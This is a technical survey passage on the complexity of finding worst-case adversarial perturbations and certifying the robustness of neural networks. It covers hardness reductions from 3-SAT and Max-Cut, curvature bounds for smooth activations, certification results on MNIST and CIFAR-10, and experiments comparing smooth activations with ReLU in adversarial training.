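A ReLU network with two hidden layers from Wurm (2026), *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives the same gap. The network encodes a formula, and its output at any real input is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. Its highest output over the whole space is therefore m if the formula has a solution, and at most m − 1 if it has none. Wurm's theorems involve no penalty, but multiplying the output by the same K again makes the two cases differ by at least γn/8.

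The argument also covers cross-entropy. With two labels, let the wrong label's lead, s, be Kg plus a large constant. The loss ln(1 + eˢ) is only slightly above s when s is large, so there is still a gap in the highest penalised loss between formulas with a solution and those without. With four variables, γ = 4 and a constant of 8, that maximum is at least 6 if the formula has a solution and at most 4.02 if it has none.

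### Rounding off the kinks

Softplus with sharpness β is never below ReLU and never more than ln 2/β above it. The weights on the units in g, taken without their signs, add up to 6n + m. Replacing every ReLU with softplus therefore changes g by at most (6n + m) ln 2/β. If

$$\beta>4\ln 2\,(6n+m),$$

the change in g is below ¼, and the change in h is below γn/16. The maximum of h is then above −3γn/16 if the formula has a solution and below −3γn/16 if it has none. The required β grows only in proportion to the size of the formula, so the translation from 3-SAT is still fast. Doubling β leaves a gap of at least γn/16 between the two cases, which is enough room for rounding errors.

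The example formula with four variables and three clauses needs β above 74.9. With γ = 1 and β = 75, the penalised objective takes these values:

| Input (A, B, C, D) | With ReLU | With softplus |
|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½, ½), the data point | −2.00 | −1.93 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), one false clause | −1.50 | −1.57 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0), a solution | −0.50 | −0.59 |

The dividing line is at −0.75, and only the solution is above it. (This small formula is an easy one, since one can climb from the second input to the third by raising B alone.)

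The same smooth network also shows that replacing ReLU with a smooth activation doesn't make the constrained problem tractable in general. The corners of the cube lie in the box that allows each coordinate to change by ½, and on the boundary of the ball of radius √n/2. Over either set, the maximum of the smoothed g is above −¼ if the formula has a solution and below −¾ if it has none.

### How far the penalty is below the curvature

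None of this contradicts the concavity result, which requires γ to be above L. In the smoothed network, the unit with its kink at ½ contributes upward curvature of β/2 to g along each coordinate. The other units contribute only downward curvature, and almost none of it at the centre. After multiplying by K, the upward curvature there is about

$$\frac{K\beta}{2}=\frac{\gamma\,n\beta}{8}.$$

L is therefore at least about nβ/8 times γ. The factor nβ/8 is 37.5 in the example and about 35,700 for a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses.

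If γ is raised from 1 to 40 and the example network stays the same, the objective has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. But the peak is almost exactly at the data point, because the penalty at a corner is now 20 and the loss can rise by only about 2. The search has become easy because the best perturbation is now far from the corners, which are the only places where a solution could be.

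The weights can supply the sharpness β instead of the activation. Ordinary softplus, with β = 1, gives the same function if the weights and biases going into each unit are multiplied by β and its output weight is divided by β. The construction therefore works for a fixed smooth activation if the weights may grow with the formula. The choice of activation alone does not ensure that the form of robust training proposed by Sinha and colleagues is tractable for deep learning, although they write that replacing ReLU with sigmoids or ELUs makes it so.

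How far below the curvature must γ be before the problem can become hard? For smooth losses in general, any shortfall is enough. Take the loss

$$f(z)=\frac{\gamma}{2}\|z-c\|_2^2+\kappa\,g_\beta(z),$$

where g_β is the smoothed g and κ is a small positive number. The penalty cancels the first term exactly and leaves κg_β, whose maximum still reveals whether the formula has a solution. The upward curvature of f is at most γ + κβ/2, so with κ = 0.02γ/β it exceeds γ by at most 1%. (This f is not itself a softplus network, although softplus units can imitate the quadratic term on any bounded region.)

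In that example, however, the solvable and unsolvable cases differ by only κ/2, which is about 0.00013 when γ = 1 and β = 75. An error that small in the loss would not matter in training. The difference is large in the first construction, but there γ is dozens or thousands of times smaller than the curvature. The sharp boundary therefore applies to exact solutions, and a penalty slightly below the curvature may still be strong enough in practice.

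### Narrow networks with smooth activations

The softplus network has one wide hidden layer, but in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues prove hardness for smooth networks that are deep and only six units wide. The problem is to decide, with tolerance δ, whether some input in a given convex region brings the network's output into a given target region. The answer must be "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the target, and "no" if every input keeps it more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

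They prove that this problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU, ELU and Swish, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input. The theorem covers any continuous activation that is not a polynomial, has a continuous, non-zero slope somewhere, and is easy to compute.

The proof starts from a ReLU network that stores four numbers. Each layer replaces one of them with a ReLU of a linear combination of all four and leaves the other three unchanged. Bournez and colleagues imitate such a layer with an activation ρ by using four units to carry the stored numbers forward and two more to compute the ReLU.

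Carrying a number forward is not trivial, because every unit applies ρ to whatever it receives. The solution is to use such a short stretch of ρ's graph that it is nearly straight. If ρ has a non-zero slope at a point a, then for small s

$$\frac{\rho(a+s\,x)-\rho(a)}{s\,\rho'(a)}\approx x .$$

For tanh at a = 0 with s = 0.01, an input of 1 comes out as 0.99997.

For some activations, the ReLU part works the other way round, by zooming out until the bend in the graph resembles a corner. The function GELU(βt)/β is within 0.17/β of ReLU everywhere, and the corresponding ELU function is within 1/β. Sigmoid and tanh level off in both directions, so a single unit cannot approximate ReLU this way. For those, Bournez and colleagues rely on earlier results about approximating ReLU with small networks of other activations.

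Later layers can magnify errors from earlier ones. If they can magnify an error a thousandfold, the earlier layer has to be a thousand times more accurate. Weights this accurate need only polynomially many digits, so the translation is still fast. The total error stays below δ/4, which is within the tolerance.

The same argument shows that, for some fixed error, it is NP-hard to estimate the highest or lowest output of these smooth networks to within that error. Allowing small errors therefore does not make the problem tractable in general.

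These networks are also far outside the range of the concavity result. The original ReLU network multiplies by 4 each time it moves to the next digit of its input, so after 100 moves it has magnified a small difference in the input by about 10⁶⁰. A smooth copy has to do the same, so any L for it is enormous. Bournez and colleagues point out that networks that never magnify differences cannot read digits this way, and they leave the complexity of those networks open.

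Hardness for smooth networks did not begin with this paper. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, cite an older result that estimating the highest output with a tolerance is NP-complete for networks with any Lipschitz activation, whether smooth or ReLU. They add a link between that problem and questions about several outputs at once. For example, if two outputs y₁ and y₂ must both be at least 0, two ReLU units can combine the conditions into

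$$-\text{ReLU}(-y_1)-\text{ReLU}(-y_2),$$

which is at least 0 exactly when both conditions hold. Repeating this step turns any combination of linear conditions on the outputs into a question about one highest output, and the network grows only in proportion to the length of the conditions.

### Exact answers may be out of reach

Without a tolerance, smooth networks look harder than ReLU networks. A solver can always settle the question for a ReLU network eventually by checking each of the finitely many combinations of unit states. Smooth networks have no such finite list, and nobody knows whether the exact problem is decidable, meaning that some program can answer every instance correctly.

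Isac and colleagues connect this to a question the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had shown that a program can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical words, including "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether this remains true when the statements also use the exponential function.

One direction of the connection is simple. If σ is the sigmoid, the equation y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ, and tanh can be rewritten in a similar way. A program of the kind Tarski asked about could therefore verify any sigmoid or tanh network.

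For the other direction, Isac and colleagues have to express multiplication and exponentials through activation functions. Multiplication follows from logarithms, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive numbers. For x between 0 and 1, they get the logarithm from the identity

$$\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\ln\big(\text{ReLU}(x)+1\big)=\ln x .$$

The third term is an activation called NLReLU, which few networks use. The equivalence therefore holds for networks that may combine sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU. For networks with only sigmoid or only tanh units, the proof shows that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make exact verification decidable, but a negative answer might not make it undecidable. Isac and colleagues also cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

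The answer to Tarski's question may well be yes. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) recounts that Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved this on the assumption that Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. In September 2026, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still described decidability as a conjecture.

Bournez and colleagues list hardness results by Wurm for exact verification with other activations, in networks that may also contain units that pass their input along unchanged. If the activation is any nonlinear polynomial, the problem is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It is at least that hard for ELU, arctan and the bell-shaped Gaussian. Such problems are at least as hard as those in NP, and most complexity theorists suspect that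 some are harder.

These results have little bearing on adversarial training, which never needs the exact maximum. With a tolerance, the problem is in NP for both ReLU and the common smooth activations. The results matter more to anyone who wants an exact solver for smooth networks, because no one can currently guarantee that such a solver will always finish.

### Quadratics over boxes and balls

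The shape of the allowed set can matter more than the smoothness of the loss, as quadratic functions show. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so it has no kinks or steep cliffs to trap a search. Maximising one over a box is still NP-hard. The proof uses Max-Cut, a well-known NP-hard problem: divide the points of a network diagram into two groups so that as many connecting lines as possible run between the groups. Give each point i a coordinate zᵢ between −1 and 1, and maximise

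$$q(z)=\frac14\sum_{\text{lines }(i,j)}(z_i-z_j)^2 .$$

This function curves upwards or is flat in every direction, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. At a corner, each line contributes 1 if its two ends have opposite signs and 0 if they have the same sign. The maximum of q is therefore the size of the largest cut. For three points that are all connected to each other, the maximum is 2, which q reaches at (1, −1, 1), for example.

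The problem can be hard without large weights or large perturbations. Max-Cut is NP-hard even when every point has exactly three lines, and in that case L is at most 3 however many points there are. Shrinking the box by a factor of ten divides every value of q by 100 and changes nothing else, so the exact problem is equally hard in a box of any size. This hardness comes entirely from the curvature, because the gradient of q is zero at the centre. Where the gradient is not zero, the linear part of the loss dominates in a small enough box, and FGSM comes close to the maximum.

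Over a Euclidean ball, by contrast, a quadratic is easy to maximise. Let the loss be g·z + ½zᵀAz, where g is its gradient at the data point and A is its Hessian, and let the radius be ε. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues aᵢ, the best perturbation normally has the form

$$z_i=\frac{g_i}{\lambda-a_i},$$

with a single number λ that is at least as large as every eigenvalue. If this perturbation would be too long, one raises λ, which shortens it. A simple search over one number is therefore enough, even with millions of coordinates. For eigenvalues 2 and −1, g = (1, 1) and ε = 1, the search gives λ ≈ 3.03 and the perturbation (0.97, 0.25).

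The number λ plays the role of γ in the penalised problem. Every quadratic over a ball is thus equivalent to a penalised problem whose penalty is at least as large as the upward curvature, except when λ equals the largest eigenvalue. In that case the penalised problem has many solutions, and one must add enough of the corresponding eigenvector to reach the edge of the ball. This happens for kt²/2 at t = 0, where no γ makes 1 and −1 the only solutions.

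The ball constraint makes the search easy here only because the loss is quadratic. Searching over a ball is still hard for the smooth 3-SAT network, because its curvature varies from point to point.

The choice of distance matters just as much in the penalised problem. Sinha and colleagues note that their guarantee fails if the penalty is the square of the largest change to any coordinate, which is the distance that corresponds to a box constraint, because this penalty does not curve in every direction. At the perturbation (1, 0), for instance, the second coordinate can move anywhere between −1 and 1 without changing the penalty.

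The condition γ > L guarantees an easy search only when the penalty grows with Euclidean distance, as Max-Cut shows. If the penalty is instead γ/2 times the square of the largest change, the penalised version of q has maximum 0 when γ is at least twice the size of the largest cut, and is unbounded otherwise. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard. In a graph of 100 points with three lines at each, the largest cut has between 75 and 150 lines, so the difficult values of γ are between 150 and 300, far above L, which is at most 3.

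### Flat regions and saturated sigmoids

Gradient ascent can also fail on a smooth loss that is nearly flat where the search begins. When a sigmoid's input is far from zero, the sigmoid is saturated, meaning its output is close to 0 or 1 and its slope is tiny.

Suppose the loss is σ(400(t − 0.1)), the data point is at t = 0, and γ = 2. The loss is almost 0 at the data point and rises to almost 1 just beyond t = 0.1, so the best perturbation is about 0.12, with a penalised value of about 0.985. But the slope at the data point is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so even with perfect arithmetic, gradient ascent stops at a separate peak less than 10⁻¹⁴ from where it started. The loss's upward curvature reaches about 15,400, so γ = 2 is much too weak for the concavity result. With γ above 15,400, the penalty at t = 0.1 would be at least 77, and staying near the data point would be best.

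Rounding makes the flatness worse. At an input of 20, the sigmoid's slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning, the sigmoid's output rounds to exactly 1, so the usual slope formula, σ(1 − σ), gives exactly 0.

Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli proposed saturation as a defence in 2017, and reported that saturated networks resisted gradient attacks. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, tried to reproduce this by training three-layer networks with a penalty that pushed the hidden units into the flat parts of their activations. They then measured accuracy with no attack, under FGSM, and under FGSM with a more stable estimate of the gradient:

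| Network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

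To stabilise the gradient, Brendel and Bethge scaled down the inputs to the sigmoids while computing it. The hidden units' outputs stayed close to 0 or 1, but their slopes became large enough to compute. The resulting perturbation reduced the original saturated network's accuracy to 1.7%. Without access to Nayebi and Ganguli's code, Brendel and Bethge could not be sure that the same attack would break Nayebi and Ganguli's networks.

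The ReLU rows show that this failure can happen without a smooth activation. In the saturated ReLU network, the flat part was in the softmax, the smooth function that turns the final scores into probabilities. Scaling down those scores was enough to make the attack work again.

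## How large a perturbation the guarantee covers

The concavity guarantee holds only when the penalty γ is larger than the smoothness constant L, but a large γ also keeps the perturbation short. If the guarantee covers only perturbations much shorter than those an attacker would use, it has little practical value.

The distance from x to the peak x\* is the length of the loss gradient at x\* divided by γ. Let G be the greatest length the loss gradient can have at any input. For every γ above L,

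$$\|x^*-x\|_2=\frac{\|\nabla\ell(x^*)\|_2}{\gamma}\ \le\ \frac{G}{\gamma}\ <\ \frac{G}{L}.$$

The reach of the guarantee is the ratio G/L. Multiplying the loss by a constant scales G and L by the same factor, so the reach stays the same. Doubling the first-layer weights of a network with one hidden layer can double G and quadruple L, which halves the reach.

The gradient at the unperturbed input gives a sharper estimate. Let g be its length. On the way from x to x\*, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance, and therefore

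$$\frac{g}{\gamma+L}\ \le\ \|x^*-x\|_2\ \le\ \frac{g}{\gamma-L}.$$

For example, when γ = 2L, the length of the perturbation is between g/(3L) and g/L. The perturbation is zero for an input where the loss is flat.

### From a penalty to a radius

An attacker usually has a fixed radius ε rather than a penalty γ on distance. But the penalised solution x\* is also the worst input in the ball around x whose radius r is the distance from x to x\*, so one can solve the problem for a chosen ε by adjusting γ until r equals ε. Lowering γ never decreases r, and r varies continuously as long as γ stays above L, so bisection finds the right γ if one exists.

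As γ falls towards L, the lower bound on the distance approaches g/(2L). Gradient ascent with bisection therefore provably solves the ball problem for every radius below g/(2L). It can never do so for a radius above G/L, because no γ above L moves the input that far. Whether it can for radii between g/(2L) and G/L depends on the input.

### One hidden layer, with numbers

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output s, the wrong label's lead. Suppose the first weight matrix has norm 5, meaning that it stretches no vector more than fivefold, and that the output weights are at most 1 in size and form a vector of length 3. Then

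$$G\le 5\cdot 3\cdot\max|\sigma'|,\qquad L\le 5^2\cdot 1\cdot\max|\sigma''|.$$

The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼ and its second derivative at most 0.096, which gives G = 3.75 and L ≈ 2.4. The table compares it with other activations, using these upper bounds as G and L:

| Activation | G | L | Reach for the lead s | Reach for cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 3.75 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
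| Softplus, β = 1 | 15 | 6.25 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| tanh | 15 | 19.2 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 15 | 62.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

For softplus, the reach for s is 2.4/β. As β increases, softplus approaches ReLU and the reach shrinks to zero, so the guarantee covers nothing in the limit.

The last column is smaller because cross-entropy, ln(1 + eˢ), adds as much as G²/4 to the curvature. The reach in that column cannot exceed 4/G, even for a linear network.

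Cross-entropy also flattens out where the network is confident in the correct label. If the sigmoid network gives the wrong label a probability of 1%, the loss gradient has a norm of at most 0.0375. With the penalty γ set to twice the curvature bound, the worst perturbation then has a norm of at most 0.006. Training with this penalty would barely move the examples that the network already classifies confidently.

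### Turning the bound into a method

In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi avoid this flattening by maximising the lead s directly. They start from a formula for the Hessian of a network of any depth:

$$\nabla_x^2 s=\sum_I B_I^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(F_I\odot\sigma''(z_I)\big)\,B_I .$$

The sum runs over the hidden layers. For layer I, z_I holds the inputs to its units, B_I the derivatives of those inputs with respect to x, and F_I the derivatives of s with respect to the units' outputs. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With one hidden layer, this is the Hessian given at the beginning, where B is the first weight matrix and F holds the output weights.

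The weights and the activation's largest slope bound the sizes of B_I and F_I for any input. Multiplying these bounds by the activation's largest second derivative and summing over the layers gives K, an upper bound on the absolute value of every eigenvalue. For one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi also account for signs. Softplus is convex, so a unit with a negative output weight adds no upward curvature to s, and a smaller γ is enough.

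To attack within radius ε, the program bisects over values of γ that are at least the proven bound. It tries up to 30 values and takes up to 20 gradient steps of size 1/(γ + K) for each. If the resulting perturbation has length ε, it is the worst one in the ball. If it is shorter than ε even at the smallest permitted γ, the attack is not proven optimal, but the highest lead in the ball is still at most φ + γε²/2, where φ is the maximum of the penalised objective.

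The same computation can also find the nearest adversarial point. To do this, the program looks for a γ at which the wrong label's lead at the peak is exactly zero, so that the peak lies on the decision boundary. The wrong label then has no positive lead at any closer input.

The peak often falls short of the boundary, and Singla and Feizi then certify the distance r to the peak. This is valid but ignores the margin left at the peak. If the right label is still ahead by m there, the concavity argument proves that the boundary is at least √(r² + 2m/γ) away. With r = 1, m = 2 and γ = 5.5, the bound is 1.31 instead of 1.

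### Results on MNIST

Singla and Feizi trained sigmoid networks with 1,024 units in each hidden layer. They count the output as a layer, so their two-layer network has one hidden layer. Some of the networks had an extra term in the training loss, a small weight times K, to keep the curvature down. They then recorded how often the program proved that it had found the worst perturbation of length 0.5, and how often it provably found the nearest adversarial point:

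| Layers | Weight on K | Accuracy without attack | Worst perturbation proved | Nearest point proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0 | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0 | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

All six networks use the same smooth activation, so the activation alone did very little to increase the size of perturbation the guarantee covers. Limiting the curvature increased it, but lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3 points.

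The zeros follow from the formula for the distance. A perturbation of length 0.5 requires a gradient of length at least γ/2 at the peak. For the four-layer network without regularisation, K averages about 344,000, so the gradient would have to be longer than 170,000.

This is also why the last column is lower than the one before it. Proving the worst perturbation requires a reach of only 0.5, but the nearest adversarial point is usually further away.

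For certified accuracy, the share of test digits that the network classifies correctly and that provably keep their label, Singla and Feizi used softplus networks and a radius of 1.58. That is about a sixth of the average length of an MNIST digit, which Sinha and colleagues put at 9.21. Singla and Feizi trained on the perturbations found by their own attack and kept the term in K. For comparison, they took two methods that train on an upper bound on the loss, which they class as interval-bound training. The table gives the better of the two on ReLU networks:

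| Layers | Curvature method: accuracy without attack | Certified | Interval-bound: accuracy without attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

At radius 0.5 the gap was smaller, with 95.5% against 91.4% for two layers. The results at 1.58 depend heavily on the weight on K. For four layers, a weight of 0.01 gave a certified accuracy of only 6.25%, and the 53.19% required a weight of 0.07.

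All these figures need a caveat because Singla and Feizi, by default, test only one wrong label per digit, the one with the second-highest score. A digit proven safe from being misclassified as that label might still be misclassified as another. Interval-bound methods normally cover all nine wrong labels, so the comparison may favor the curvature method.

The method had much less success on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the regularised sigmoid networks classified 45% to 50% of the images correctly without any attack, and their certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 18% to 27%. Fully connected networks do badly on these images anyway, so curvature only partly explains the low accuracy.

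### Curvature and depth

For the sigmoid networks that they trained on perturbed digits, Singla and Feizi compare K with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at any test digit. Both figures are averages over pairs of a right and a wrong label:

| Layers | Weight on K | Largest curvature at test digits | Proven bound K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.2 | 72 |
| 3 | 0 | 19.2 | 3,295 |
| 4 | 0 | 87.0 | 343,582 |
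| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

The true largest curvature lies between the two columns, the measured curvature and the proven bound. Without regularisation, the measured curvature rises about 12-fold from two layers to four, while the proven bound rises nearly 5,000-fold. For tanh, the bound reaches 37 million at four layers. The bound probably grows mostly because it becomes looser, but a proof still has to use it.

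Ordinary adversarial training can make a network accurate under attack without making that accuracy provable. A three-layer sigmoid network trained on PGD examples kept 96.14% accuracy under a PGD attack of radius 0.5, but its certified accuracy from K was 0%. The curvature method lowered accuracy under attack slightly, to 95.70%, but raised certified accuracy to 94.99%.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a general rule for how curvature builds up. If a network first applies a function p and then a function q, the smoothness constant of the whole is at most

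$$L_{q\circ p}\ \le\ C_q\,L_p+L_q\,C_p^2 ,$$

where C is the most that a function can stretch distances. The curvature of the earlier part passes through the later one, which stretches it by C_q. The later part adds its own curvature, which grows with the square of the stretching that came before it.

Suppose every layer stretches distances by at most 2 and has a smoothness constant of 1. The rule then bounds the network's smoothness constant by 1, 6, 28 and 120 for one to four layers, and by 523,776 for ten. The bound on the gradient only doubles with each layer, reaching 1,024 at ten layers, so the reach falls from 2 with one layer to 0.13 with four and 0.002 with ten.

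If no layer stretches distances, the products stay at 1 and the contributions add up, so ten such layers have a bound of 10 and a reach of 0.1. The reach still shrinks with depth, but only in inverse proportion to the number of layers. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses intermediate layers that don't stretch distances, and its bounds on the Hessian are sums over the layers.

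Randomised smoothing also limits curvature, regardless of the network's depth or activation. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the network's decisions. Singla and Feizi prove that for Gaussian noise with standard deviation t, no eigenvalue of the averaged function's Hessian exceeds 1/t² in size, even for a ReLU network. But a program can only estimate the average by sampling. Singla and Feizi used 100,000 samples per image, with a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

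### What a Hessian check at a data point can prove

Sinha and colleagues did not use a proven bound on curvature in their MNIST experiment. With a penalty of γ ≈ 0.74, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the 60,000 training images. When they trained another network with half that penalty, the share fell below 90%. They conclude that WRM becomes a heuristic, like the other attacks, when the adversary's budget is large.

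Even the 98% is weaker than it sounds if it rests on the suggested Hessian check, which is evaluated only at the training examples. Strong concavity must hold across a whole region, and the Hessian at one point doesn't determine the curvature elsewhere. In the earlier example with the loss σ(400(t − 0.1)), the curvature at the data point t = 0 is less than 10⁻¹², far below the penalty γ = 2, so the check passes even though gradient ascent misses the best perturbation.

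A ReLU network can pass the same check. The earlier loss ReLU(z) + 2 ReLU(−z) has no curvature at z = 0.1, but with γ = 1 the ascent from there stops at the lower of two peaks. The check therefore cannot distinguish smooth networks from ReLU networks.

The depth table shows roughly how much a pointwise check could miss. For the four-layer network without regularisation, γ = 100 would look sufficient at a typical test digit, but the proven bound requires γ = 343,582.

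A complete proof does not need a bound over the whole space, though. Entesari and colleagues define an *anchored* smoothness constant L(x), which compares the gradient at the data point x with the gradient everywhere else, and ignores all other pairs of inputs. It is never larger than L. If γ is above L(x), every point where h is flat lies within

$$R=\frac{g}{\gamma-L(x)}$$

of x, and gradient ascent with small enough steps cannot leave that ball. It is therefore enough to show that h is strongly concave inside it.

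A Hessian computed at x can do that if the Hessian changes slowly. Let λ be its largest eigenvalue at x, and suppose the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance. Then h is strongly concave at every point closer to x than (γ − λ)/M. With γ = 3, L(x) = 2, g = 0.1, λ = 1 and M = 10, the flat points lie within 0.1 of x and the check covers distances below 0.2, so the proof holds.

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents the first practical algorithm for bounding M in fully connected networks with smooth activations. The algorithm would not help with the MNIST network of Sinha and colleagues, which uses ELU, because the second derivative of ELU jumps at zero, so no finite M exists.

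Singla and Feizi tried another local approach. They computed a certificate from the global bound, recalculated the curvature bound inside the certified ball, and repeated this five times. For an ordinary two-layer sigmoid network, the average certified radius rose from 0.50 to 0.58. For a network they had already regularised, it rose only from 1.57 to 1.60. For deeper networks, a simple version of the method brought no significant improvement.

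For certification alone, Entesari and colleagues dispense with the search. If the right label leads by m at x, and g is the length of the gradient of the wrong label's lead, the label cannot change within

$$\frac{\sqrt{g^2+2L(x)\,m}-g}{L(x)} .$$

In the sigmoid example with m = 1 and g = 3, using 2.4 for L(x), this gives a certified radius of 0.30, compared with 1/3.75 ≈ 0.27 from the slope bound alone. The curvature bound also shows that a step of about 0.40 along the gradient must change the label, so the decision boundary is between 0.30 and 0.40 away. With softplus at β = 10 and the same m and g, the certified radius is 0.14, and the bound is too loose to guarantee that any step changes the label.

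### Boxes and larger budgets

These results use Euclidean distance, but image attacks usually limit the change to each pixel. The corresponding penalty depends on the square of the largest change and does not curve in every direction, so Sinha and colleagues use a heuristic instead.

One can instead enclose the box in a ball, but in high dimensions the ball must be large. A box that lets each MNIST pixel change by 0.1 has corners 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its centre. At γ ≈ 0.74, the upper bound on the loss in that ball is φ + 2.9. Guessing at random among ten digits has a loss of 2.3, so the bound is too loose to be useful. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values and changes of up to 8/255, the corners are 1.74 from the centre.

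The closed-form certificate of Entesari and colleagues extends to boxes because it needs no concave objective, but boxes require a different smoothness constant. This constant measures the input change by its largest coordinate and the gradient change by the sum of its coordinates. For an MNIST image, it can be up to 784 times the Euclidean constant.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) object in *MixTrain* that WRM gives a useful upper bound on the loss only for very small perturbations, for example those with a Euclidean radius of 0.1 or less. A rough calculation suggests that the actual limit could be higher than 0.1 or much lower.

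The bound φ + γε²/2 guarantees a correct label when it is below ln 2. With γ ≈ 0.74, this requires ε to be below 1.37, and ε can approach 1.37 only for an image where φ is close to zero. So if the inner problem is concave around an image, the certificate might cover more than ten times the radius that Wang and colleagues allow. But if γ had to exceed a proven curvature bound like the one for the unregularised four-layer network, the largest possible radius would be 0.002.

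## Whether smooth activations make trained networks more robust

Standard adversarial training sets a hard limit on how much each pixel can change instead of choosing a penalty γ above L, so the concavity guarantee does not establish which activation gives the more robust network in practice. Researchers therefore test this by training the same network with different activations and attacking each version.

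### Changing only the gradients

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Cihang Xie and colleagues made the first strong case for smooth activations. They conjectured that the jump in ReLU's slope degrades the gradients, and that this hurts adversarial training more than ordinary training because adversarial training uses gradients both to find the perturbation and to update the weights.

To separate the two uses, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the network and changed only how the program computes gradients. The program first runs the input forward through the layers to get the output, then works backwards, multiplying by each unit's slope. In this backward pass, they replaced ReLU's slope with that of softplus at β = 10, which is 1/(1 + e^(−10t)) for input t. A unit with input −0.1 then passes back 27% of the gradient it receives, whereas with ReLU's slope it would pass back nothing.

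They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. The attack used in training took a single PGD step, with changes of up to 4/255. They then tested each network against 200 steps of PGD with the same limit:

| Where softplus replaces ReLU | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Backward pass of the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
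| Backward pass of the weight update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both backward passes | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better gradients raised accuracy under attack by 1.5 points when used for the attack and by 2.8 points when used for the weight update, so ReLU's poor gradients did more harm there than in the inner maximisation. Adding a second PGD step with ReLU's own gradients raised accuracy under attack by 0.6 points, and Xie and colleagues accept that extra computation can make up for the poor gradients in the attack. Extra training did not make up for them in the weight update, since training for twice as long lowered accuracy under attack by 1.8 points, although it raised accuracy without attack by 2.6.

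They also directly measured how smoother gradients affect the attack. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, one PGD step lowered accuracy to 48.7% with ReLU's gradients and to 48.0% with softplus's. Taking 200 steps lowered accuracy to 33.0%, so the number of steps mattered far more than the smoothness of the gradients.

Replacing ReLU in the forward pass as well gave larger gains. Softplus with β = 10 reached 38.7% accuracy under attack, and Swish reached 42.3%, with 69.7% on unperturbed images. Xie and colleagues tested whether the gain came from these functions responding to negative inputs, which ReLU sets to zero. They used an activation that is also exactly zero for negative inputs and rounds the corner only on the positive side. It reached 40.3% under attack, so most of the gain does not depend on responding to negative inputs.

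Another test used ELU, which is smooth only at scale 1. Accuracy under attack was 41.1% at scale 1 and 33.2% at scale 2, while a variant of ELU that stays smooth at scale 2 had 40.6%. The gap at scale 2 suggests that kinks reduce robustness, but ELU's steeper slope could also contribute. Its slope reaches 2 just left of zero, while the variant's never exceeds 1, so ELU units can amplify a perturbation more.

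Xie and colleagues reached 58.6% accuracy under attack with Swish and a much larger network. The previous best, 47.0%, came from a network that already used softplus, so the 11.6-point difference does not measure the benefit of replacing ReLU.

### Jumps that smooth activations leave in place

A finding in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) may explain why the weight update would suffer more than the attack. A tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to a different part of the allowed set, which can make the gradient of the worst-case loss jump. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

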